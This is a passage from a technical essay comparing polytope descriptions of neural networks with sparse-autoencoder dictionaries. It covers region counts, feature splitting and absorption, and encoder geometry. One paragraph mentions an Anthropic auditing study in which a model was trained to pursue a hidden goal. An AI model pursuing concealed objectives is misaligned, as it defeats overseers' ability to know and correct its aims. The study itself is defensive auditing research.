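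The earlier network with a third neuron, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), is a small example. Its matrix is t s_1 (1, 1) + t s_2 (1, −1), where t is the state of the third neuron. Turning on the first neuron adds (1, 1) to the map if the third neuron is on and nothing if it is off, so the first neuron no longer has a fixed effect that a catalogue could record once.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, wrote out the general case for networks without biases. The output is a sum over every path from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along the path and by the on-off states of the neurons it passes through. With d inputs and L hidden layers of w neurons each, there are d·w^L paths. A handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 192 hidden neurons and about 206 million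 paths.

Describing a polytope by its active paths is compositional in a strict sense. The list of paths is the same for every input, each path recurs in many polytopes, and polytopes differ only in which paths are active. But the list of 206 million paths is far too long to read, and the paths aren't independent, because just 192 neurons determine which ones are active.

Two inputs that share only some of their active neurons also share an even smaller fraction of their active paths. Suppose that each input turns on 32 neurons in each of the three layers, and that 24 of the 32 in each layer are the same for both inputs. Starting from any one input entry, each input has 32³ = 32,768 active paths, and 24³ = 13,824 of these are shared. The two inputs therefore share 75% of their active neurons but only 42% of their active paths.

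Transformers are even harder to describe with polytopes because attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, multiplies activations from different positions together. Black and colleagues left open how to extend polytopes to attention.

### How many regions does a network really have?

One reply to the objection is that the catalogue might be shorter than the worst case suggests. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N regions, and some networks come close to exponential growth. For example, 34 carefully set neurons can produce a sawtooth function with 1,024 teeth. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, showed that adding a little random noise to the weights and biases of such networks removes most of their regions.

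In a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line through the input space provably grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however many layers the network has. A line enters a new region each time it crosses some neuron's threshold. A neuron adds many regions only if its input swings back and forth across its threshold, which is unlikely unless the swings are large or the threshold is in just the right place. So a typical neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions instead of multiplying the number from earlier layers. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the count along a line stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training.

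Their other paper from 2019 extends this to more dimensions. For n input dimensions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)^n / n!, where N is the number of neurons and T is a constant that depends on the network's weights and biases. In a plane, the number of regions is about N²/2, so a network with 96 neurons should have about 4,608, compared with an upper limit of 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28. Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number by training such networks to memorize random labels for points in a plane, a task on which more regions would help, but it rose by only a small factor.

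This shortens the list of polytopes but doesn't give them any shared parts, so it challenges only the objection's claim about how many there are. Even in two dimensions, 96 neurons produce 4,608 regions, 48 times the number of neurons.

The formula above applies only when the network has more neurons than input dimensions. Otherwise the bound is 2^N, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes. The 96-neuron network that Hanin and Rolnick trained on digits has 784 inputs, so their theorem does not improve on 2^96 for the full input space. They measured the low counts on lines and planes through that space. Language models have activation spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the figure of 10^748 for a single layer already accounts for the dimension.

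A catalogue of polytopes could leave out those that no real input reaches. It would then need at most one entry per input, which may still be a great many. Sharkey argued in 2024 that a description with a separate entry for every data point grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas one with reusable parts can cover a new combination of them with little added length.

### Does merging similar regions help?

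Black and colleagues grouped nearby polytopes with similar maps to shorten the catalogue. If this works, some combinations of features can share an entry because the network processes them in nearly the same way.

When nearby polytopes have similar maps, the rank-one sum shows that the similarity comes from shared terms. If two inputs each turn on 1,000 neurons in a single hidden layer and their patterns differ in 40 places, their matrices have 980 terms in common. Merging the polytopes hides these shared parts.

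Merging also leaves k at 1. Suppose that 10 of the 20 features in the earlier example hardly affect the map. Merging reduces the catalogue from about a million entries to 1,024, because each combination that the network treats differently still needs its own entry. A dictionary can drop the same 10 features and keep only 10 directions.

### Directions in the space of codes

A more promising reply is that even a single polytope's description can have parts, because its code is a long list of ones and zeros, which can be broken up. Sharkey gave this answer to the question about the duck, suggesting that researchers might look for directions in the space of codes instead of in activation space. A code can cover several layers, so each direction would roughly describe a pathway through the network. If no neuron took part in more than one of these directions, one could understand the network by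 adding them up. But Sharkey strongly expected the directions to interact, and didn't yet know how to get around that.

The polytope codes for two features don't always add up to the code for both together, even though the features' contributions to a neuron's input do add up. Suppose the "sunny day" feature adds 0.4 to a neuron's input, the "duck" feature also adds 0.4, and the neuron's bias is −0.6. Neither feature turns the neuron on by itself, but together they bring its input to 0.2, and it switches on. The code for a duck in sunlight then has a 1 for this neuron, while the codes for "duck" and "sunny day" both have a 0.

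Another problem with the commenter's idea of flipping a subset of neurons is that the new pattern may not exist. In the three-neuron network, some inputs have the pattern (1, 0, 1). Flipping the first entry gives (0, 0, 1), which no input can have, because the third neuron is always off when the other two are.

Still, the codes of trained networks are worth trying to decompose, because they can hold much of what a network has learned. Lakshminarayanan and Singh fixed the on-off states that a network had learned for each image and trained a second set of weights to go with them. The result was about as accurate on new images as an ordinary ReLU network when the states came from late in the first network's training, but less accurate when they came from early in training.

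There is also some evidence of simple structure in neurons' on/off patterns. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied the last layer of GPT-2 small on 500,000 tokens, counting a neuron as on if its output was above 0.1. Seven neurons were on for most tokens. An eighth was on for 94.7% of the tokens for which all seven were off, but for only 0.5% of those for which all seven were on. Eight neurons have 256 possible on/off combinations, but the states of these eight largely follow a single pattern, with the eighth neuron opposite to the other seven.

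Balogh tested 1,000 random sets of eight neurons with similar firing rates, and none showed as strong a dependence. An untrained copy of the model didn't show it at all. But the group contains only eight of 3,072 neurons, and Balogh found no such arrangement in the model's middle layers. The on-off states predicted whether a token needed nonlinear processing as well as the full activations did, with about 79% accuracy in both cases. But they lost information about the size of the layer's correction, accounting for 22% of its variation compared with 36% for the full activations.

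A toy model shows what a compositional code might look like. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineered a small trained network and found that it used sparse codes over its neurons, much like a scheme theorists had proposed in 2024. In such a code, each feature uses a small set of neurons, and these sets overlap only a little. For example, if each feature used a random five neurons out of 100, two features would share 0.25 neurons on average, so the neurons for a combination would be nearly the union of the separate sets. The resemblance is suggestive but not exact, since the theory concerns yes/no logic and the network computes continuous values. Whether deeper networks do anything similar is an open question.

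Nobody appears to have found such a basis for the codes of a trained language model. The closest published method may be the one in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025). It collects an MLP layer's neuron activations on many inputs and approximates each input's activations as a sum of a limited number of neuron groups, with non-negative coefficients. The same group can appear in many inputs and alongside different groups, so k is no longer 1. Multiplying a group by the layer's output weights also gives a direction in the residual stream, which shows what the group contributes to the rest of the model. But because the method factors the neurons' real-valued activations rather than their on-off states, its parts are directions in activation space, and it doesn't show which thresholds an input must cross for a group to become active.

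## Why did most of the field choose dictionary learning, and how has the choice held up?

The polytope paper came out in September 2022, the same month as *Toy Models of Superposition*. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had co-written the polytope paper, published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They had moved from looking for regions to asking whether a simple sparse autoencoder could find feature directions.

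They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about five of them. Then they trained an SAE on these points, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. For each true direction, they measured its cosine similarity to the closest direction in the dictionary, where 1 is a perfect match. To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, as long as the penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. It still worked when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary.

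The results on a real network were much weaker. The team trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and applied SAEs to its MLP activations. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes. They expected dictionaries that had found the true features to agree, since only one of the many possible answers is correct. The average similarity never exceeded about 0.4.

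Even the largest dictionaries, with about 100,000 latents, had no dead latents (ones that never activate). The team took this as very weak evidence that the model represented more than 100,000 features, although its residual stream had only 256 dimensions. They warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later suspected the SAEs had needed more training, and regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because many people read too much into it.

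### Stronger results in 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two existing models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Most of the work was on the residual stream, and each training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

The latents were scored automatically. GPT-4 read text on which a latent was highly active and wrote a short description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. On average, latents scored well above random directions, the individual dimensions of the residual stream, and the directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA).

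The scores were still modest. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The SAE's advantage also shrank deeper in the model. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE offered hardly any improvement in the final layer. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model predicts text as poorly as if it were guessing among 40 equally likely tokens.

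A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a more detailed study of a simpler network. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of the researchers rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which were which, looking at weak as well as strong activations. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This was much better evidence than the informal reading of examples behind the polytope clusters.

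They also studied a few latents closely. One responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. The SAE had learned only from activations, so these effects on the output are independent evidence that the network uses the latent's direction.

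### Which reasons did researchers give at the time?

The early papers argued mainly that descriptions should have reusable parts. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the volume of activation space grows exponentially with a model's size, and that they saw no way to understand it without breaking it into independent components. Black and colleagues had accepted a similar objection to their own clusters.

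Readable labels were another stated aim, and automated scoring let researchers check thousands of them. Bricken and colleagues also hoped that latents would help researchers monitor and steer a model. Each latent has a direction that a researcher can add to or subtract from an activation. Polytopes offer no such simple control, because switching a chosen set of neurons on or off can produce an activation pattern that no input would cause.

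Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms but preferred SAEs because they scale easily to very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might find features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is similar to an MLP layer, so it should separate features about as well as one.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also describes a failed attempt to get neurons with single meanings by training models without superposition, which the Conjecture team had considered as a fallback. The paper explains the failure with an example. Suppose four features are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. If the neuron is on for just one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of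 the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

In the forum discussion of the polytope paper, a commenter suggested that LayerNorm should strongly favor meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes, because its rescaling depends on every feature present and could move a vector into a different polytope. Black and colleagues replied that this seemed reasonable, but that explanations would probably still have to account for nonlinearities.

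SAEs had a practical advantage over polytopes because they don't need piecewise-linear units. An SAE needs only a sample of activations, so it works equally well on a residual stream or on neurons with a smooth activation function. The Conjecture team's own language model used a smooth function called GELU, so it had no exact polytopes. But the early papers based their case for SAEs on superposition, so this advantage is better seen as a later explanation of why SAEs became popular.

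The 2023 experiments didn't compare latents with polytopes either. Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with other kinds of directions, and Bricken and colleagues compared them with neurons. Their results were strong evidence against using neurons as units.

### Four ways to judge a description

In April 2024, Sharkey explicitly compared dictionary latents with polytopes, using four criteria. Two apply to the mathematical description, which lists a network's parts without saying what they mean. It should match the network's behavior closely (accuracy) and use few parts (length). The other two apply to the semantic description, which explains in words what the parts do. It should make correct predictions and use few words.

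Sharkey judged by these criteria that neurons and polytopes both make descriptions too long, although polytopes may capture the network's nonlinear structure more accurately. SAE latents seemed to do well on all four criteria. The table applies the criteria to the evidence available by then.

| Criterion | Neurons | Polytopes | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical accuracy | Exact | Exact for ReLU networks | Approximate |
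| Mathematical length | Often many active neurons per input | One region per input, but an enormous catalogue | Few active latents per input, but a large dictionary |
| Semantic accuracy | Often poor, because one label misses other meanings | Coherent examples, but no scores | Better than neurons in blind and automated tests |
| Semantic length | Several meanings for many neurons | A separate label for each combination of features | One short label, reusable across inputs |

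Polytopes are the more accurate unit, and the main advantage of latents is that they give shorter descriptions. The size of that advantage depends on whether we count the dictionary as part of the description. An SAE might describe an activation with a few dozen latents, but understanding the whole network also requires understanding the dictionary, which may contain millions of them.

An SAE's training loss covers only the two mathematical criteria. The reconstruction error encourages accuracy, and the sparsity penalty encourages short descriptions. Sharkey acknowledged that there was no formal reason to expect sparse descriptions to be easy to put into words. The case rested on the method appearing to work and on a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features.

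### How much of the network do SAEs miss?

In 2024, researchers applied SAEs to much larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers fixed this latent at a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge.

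The reconstructions were less impressive on accuracy. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE. Sharkey and colleagues note that the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

This figure is on a different scale from the much better-sounding main figure in *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which the 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The 79% compares the increase in loss from using the SAE with the increase from removing the layer altogether. If a model's loss is 3 and removing a layer raises it to 4, an SAE that recovers 79% of the difference gives a loss of 3.21.

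Compute is a stricter measure, because large increases in compute often reduce the loss only slightly. If the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a loss of 3.21, which is 7% above 3, would be expected from a model trained with about 26% of the compute. The same SAE could therefore score 79% on one measure and 26% on the other. Under this formula, the 10% figure for GPT-4 would mean a loss about 12% higher than normal.

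A 12% increase may still matter a great deal, because the missing part could include the behavior that a researcher wants to explain. SAEs also seem to miss something systematic. Sharkey and colleagues describe work showing that a linear formula can predict much of an error's size and direction from the original activation. Some researchers add an "error node" to their explanations to stand for the missing part, but its contents remain unexplained.

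Larger dictionaries reduce the error. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5% of the layer's contribution. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that if dictionaries keep getting larger and sparser, they end up with one latent for each data point. That would bring back the problem with polytopes.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a single broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third, which puzzled the researchers at first, responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

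These distinctions were real. The model's tokenizer usually joins neighboring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to come before another digit. The latent for digits correctly made digits less likely as the next token. But latents can split into many narrower ones, and one larger dictionary had over a hundred that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that there may be an ideal set of very specific features, with similar features pointing in similar directions. A small dictionary would then give a useful summary of them, and the choice of size would matter less. Sharkey was more worried, and wrote in a later review of the Conjecture report that the features SAEs learn are probably too granular. The latents also didn't form a neat hierarchy, because some merged as well as split when the dictionary grew.

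Feature absorption is harder to defend. It occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role, so the general latent stays inactive on some inputs where its feature is present. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and for the word "short", and both are present with strength 1 when it reads "short". A dictionary with a latent for each direction would need two active latents, with values that add up to 2. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own, with a value of about 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values.

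The "starts with S" latent then stays off for "short". Someone who used it to find words beginning with S would miss this one without any warning. The Arabic latent had similar gaps. It did not activate on a common prefix meaning "the", where a different Arabic latent activated instead.

Rewarding sparsity directly causes absorption, so better training on the same objective won't necessarily remove it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that hierarchical features naturally lead to absorption.

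### Is there a single right dictionary?

The Conjecture team had assumed that good dictionaries would match because there is only one right answer. But Cunningham and colleagues had already found that accuracy fell smoothly as they increased the sparsity penalty, without a sudden change to mark the correct setting. They took this as some evidence that activation space has no single correct sparse decomposition.

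Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Canonical units would form a complete set, and none would break down further. The researchers inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, and some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents were combinations. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". They recommended choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

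Even two dictionaries of the same size can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Only about 30% of the latents appeared in both dictionaries.

This seems to conflict with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found matching latents even in two separately trained transformers. Their Arabic latents, for example, had a correlation of 0.91. But the paper picked that latent and a few others partly because they were easy to analyze. Some features may be prominent enough for almost any SAE to find, while many others depend on the training run.

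Tang and colleagues show that the problem would remain even if every activation were a sum of feature directions. When a dictionary has more latents than true features, many sets of weights can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and some of them match none of the true features. In one of their synthetic tests, an SAE's error was close to zero although its directions were unrelated to the true ones.

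Training can also get stuck. Suppose two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), never occur together. One latent responds equally to both and always outputs (½, ½), while a second latent is dead. The output is wrong for both features, but no small change to the first latent's encoder alone, or to its decoder alone, would reduce the error. Training can't reach the better solution, with one latent per feature, by such steps. This may be why restarting dead latents during training helps.

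These results are consistent with the Conjecture team's success on artificial data. An SAE can find the true features, but it can also reach a low reconstruction error without finding them. Tang and colleagues improve recovery by tying some latents to feature directions, but those directions must be known in advance.

Readable labels aren't conclusive evidence either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs get similar automated interpretability scores on trained transformers and on random ones that have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test on a model with shuffled weights. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A single-token latent is easy to describe, so it can score well even if it only reflects the input text. High scores therefore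 show that people can describe the latents, but not that the network learned anything corresponding to them. Testing what happens when a latent is changed gives better evidence of that.

### Do latents help with practical tasks?

Latents might still be useful even if there is no single right dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues describe a single latent that tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than a benchmark's official labels did. But more often, no small set of latents matches the concept a researcher needs. For instance, SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. The dictionary therefore depends on the SAE's training data as well as on the network.

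In 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods, commonly linear probes, which are classifiers that learn a single direction from labeled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes that used SAE latents on more than 100 datasets. They chose conditions that might favor SAEs, such as few examples or unreliable labels. SAE probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a researcher's set of methods did not consistently improve results.

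*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering models. Prompting was the best way to steer a model. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to use the difference between the average activations with and without it. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, partly because linear probes had detected harmful requests better than SAEs.

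These comparisons weaken one of the original reasons for choosing SAEs, that their latents would work well for monitoring and steering models. But they cover only cases where the researcher already knows what to look for. Unlike a probe, which needs labeled examples of a concept, an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to label, so its defenders see it mainly as a tool for discovery.

Circuit tracing is the most prominent example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to trace the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with latents for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This goes further than labeling latents, because the researchers predicted the effect of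 a change and then checked it. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

AI companies have also tried SAEs in safety work. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other tools. The fourth failed, but it had no access to the model's weights or training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

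Many researchers have kept using dictionaries despite these problems. Tang and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning the dominant paradigm in 2025. Sharkey and colleagues concede that even a confused concept can be useful in practice, and that superposition may turn out to be a convenient assumption rather than a fact about networks. But the alternatives have improved. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that neurons can explain some behaviors about as compactly as latents, which weakens the comparison with neurons that made SAEs attractive in 2023.

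## What polytopes does a sparse autoencoder itself define?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network with thresholds, so it defines polytopes of its own. The network under study already divides its activation space into polytopes, and the SAE adds a second set of boundaries to the same space.

### From one latent to a polytope

As before, an SAE computes z = g(Wx + b) and x' = Dz + c. Latent i has row w_i of W and column d_i of D. It is active when its score, w_i·x + b_i, is above its threshold θ_i, which is zero for ReLU. Its receptive field, the set of activations x on which it is active, is therefore a half-space.

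The active set S lists the latents that are nonzero for a given activation. Knowing S means knowing one inequality for every latent in the dictionary:

w_i·x + b_i > θ_i if i is in S, and w_i·x + b_i ≤ θ_i if it isn't.

The activations that satisfy all of these form a convex polytope, as they do for a ReLU layer. Inside it, the latents in S output their scores and the rest output zero, so the decoder gives

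x' = c + the sum over i in S of (w_i·x + b_i) d_i.

Separating the part that depends on x from the part that doesn't gives

x' = (the sum over i in S of d_i w_iᵀ) x + (c + the sum over i in S of b_i d_i).

The matrix and the constant depend only on S, so the SAE applies a single affine map throughout the polytope. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) uses this to place SAEs within the spline theory of neural networks. Each active latent adds a rank-one term to the matrix, so the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of active latents.

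If every bias and threshold is zero, all the boundaries pass through the origin, so each polytope is a cone with its tip there. Many SAEs subtract a learned vector from the activation before encoding it, which moves the tip to that vector.

### An example with three latents

Suppose a JumpReLU SAE has two-dimensional inputs, no biases, and a threshold of 0.5 for every latent. Its encoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its decoder directions are the same. Latent 1 is active when x1 > 0.5, latent 2 when x2 > 0.5, and latent 3 when 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 > 0.5.

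| Active latents | Output x' | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) → (0, 0) |
| 1 | (x1, 0) | (0.7, 0) → (0.7, 0) |
| 2 | (0, x2) | (0, 0.6) → (0, 0.6) |
| 3 | (0.36x1 + 0.48x2, 0.48x1 + 0.64x2) | (0.4, 0.4) → (0.336, 0.448) |
| 1 and 3 | (1.36x1 + 0.48x2, 0.48x1 + 0.64x2) | (1, 0) → (1.36, 0.48) |
| 2 and 3 | (0.36x1 + 0.48x2, 0.48x1 + 1.64x2) | (0, 1) → (0.48, 1.64) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1.36x1 + 0.48x2, 0.48x1 + 1.64x2) | (1, 1) → (1.84, 2.12) |

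The reconstructions are poor where latents overlap, because these weights are only for easy arithmetic. Training would adjust them.

Three latents could have eight activity patterns, but only seven occur. Latents 1 and 2 can't both be active without latent 3, because if x1 and x2 are both above 0.5, then 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 is above 0.7. This rule follows from the positions of three lines, but someone who saw only the latents' activity might conclude that the third feature is a more general concept that the other two together imply.

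Trained SAEs can produce similar false hierarchies, in which one concept looks like a special case of another because of where the concepts lie. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with labels that had no hierarchy. For each cluster, they found the region where all the latents covering it were active. The regions for inner clusters contained 92–95% of the neighboring clusters farther out, while the regions for those outer clusters contained only 70–73% of the inner ones.

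A JumpReLU SAE is a discontinuous function, because crossing latent i's boundary changes the output by θ_i d_i all at once. In the example, suppose an activation moves along the first axis from the origin. The output stays at (0, 0) until x1 reaches 0.5, then jumps to (0.5, 0) as latent 1 becomes active. It jumps again at x1 ≈ 0.83, where latent 3 becomes active and adds 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4).

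A ReLU SAE with biases of −0.5 has the same polytopes, but its output doesn't jump. Past x1 = 0.5, latent 1 equals x1 − 0.5, which rises from zero. ReLU thus avoids jumps but causes the shrinkage that JumpReLU was meant to remove.

### TopK and power diagrams

With TopK, only the latents with the K highest scores are active, so the boundaries lie where two latents' scores are equal. For an active set S, the inequalities are w_i·x + b_i > w_j·x + b_j for every i in S and every j outside it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model. These SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 latents, so each active set has 16 × 32,752 = 524,032 inequalities. There are about 8 × 10^58 ways to choose 16 latents, though many of these active sets may never occur.

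Budd and colleagues found a neat description of these polytopes. A Voronoi diagram starts with a set of points, called sites, and assigns every location to its nearest site. A power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance, so a site with a larger weight gets a larger cell. Let latent i's site be its encoder vector w_i, with a weight of ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i. The adjusted squared distance from x to the site is then

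‖x − w_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² − 2b_i = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i·x + b_i).

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, a higher score means a smaller adjusted distance, so the K active latents are the K nearest sites by that distance. A K-th-order power diagram has one cell for each possible set of K nearest sites. Budd and colleagues prove that the polytopes of a TopK SAE always form such a diagram. Conversely, every K-th-order power diagram arises from some TopK SAE.

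The cells can't be arranged freely, because they also form an ordinary power diagram in which each cell's site is the average of the encoder vectors in its active set. With four latents and K = 2, the six sites are the midpoints between pairs of encoder vectors. The midpoints for pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) have the same average as the midpoints for pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), and six arbitrary sites wouldn't have this property. Budd and colleagues are right that the arrangement is constrained, but they are mistaken in giving the corners of a regular hexagon as an impossible arrangement. If the four encoder vectors are the corners and center of an equilateral triangle, their midpoints are the corners of a regular hexagon.

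Each TopK polytope is convex, but a single latent's receptive field may not be. Suppose K = 2 and the encoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with no biases. Latent 3 is active at (2, 0), where the scores are 2, 0 and 0.8, and at (0, 2), where they are 0, 2 and 0.8. Halfway between them, at (1, 1), the scores are 1, 1 and 0.8. Latent 3's score is still 0.8, but it is inactive because both other latents score higher.

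Zhang and colleagues found this in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for tokens with an "s" near the start was inactive on 682 tokens beginning with "s". On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead. This is an instance of feature absorption. In most such cases in TopK SAEs, the general latent's score was still positive but K others were higher, so the ranking removed the latent from the description even though it had detected its feature.

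### Each encoder assumes a geometry

For a latent to represent a single concept, its receptive field has to match the set of activations where that concept is present. The encoder limits the shapes a receptive field can take, and therefore which concepts a single latent can capture. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues) works out these limits. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can capture a concept only if a single flat boundary separates it from everything else. TopK without biases gives receptive fields made of cones, which suit concepts that differ in direction. It also uses the same number of latents for every activation, however complicated the concept.

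They first tested this on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centers alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of points activating the latent that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster's points that activate the latent). The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one.

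A half-space scores 0.5 if it contains the whole inner cluster and both of its outer neighbors, because its precision is then one third and its recall is 1. A better-placed half-space could include only one neighbor and score about 0.67, so training didn't find the best available boundary. But no half-space could score close to 1.

A second test used clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions within a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster, for example, needed K = 8. The rank limit explains this, because if one polytope covered a whole cluster that spread equally in m directions, a map of rank K could recover at most K/m of its variance. Several polytopes can together recover somewhat more, but evidently not much more here. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs avoided the problem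 by using more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

*AbsTopK* addresses a different limit, which is that ordinary latents can't be negative. Each one therefore covers only one end of an axis such as male–female, and the other end needs a separate latent. The AbsTopK encoder keeps the K scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". That latent's receptive field then has a piece at each end of the axis. Across four language models, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and they roughly matched the difference-in-means method that had beaten earlier SAEs at detecting concepts.

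### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues built an encoder called SpaDE to handle both of the problems they had found. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point w_i in activation space, and the encoder computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w_i‖², for every i).

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero. Suppose λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 2. The inputs to Sparsemax are then −0.2, −0.6 and −2. Subtracting −0.9 from each gives 0.7, 0.3 and −1.1, so the latents' values are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active latents can vary, and a larger λ reduces it.

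SpaDE still has flat-sided polytopes, although it uses distances. If m latents are active, latent i is one of them when

‖x − w_i‖² ≤ (the average of ‖x − w_j‖² over the active latents) + 1/(λm).

Both sides contain ‖x‖², which cancels and leaves a linear inequality. A latent's receptive field can now surround its prototype, instead of including everything beyond a hyperplane.

In the test with six clusters, SpaDE had latents with an F1 score of 1 for both inner and outer clusters. Hindupur and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar similar to English and tested the autoencoders on its activations, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents again scored 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On activations from the image model DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, SpaDE had the best single latents in every class and scored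 1 for a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

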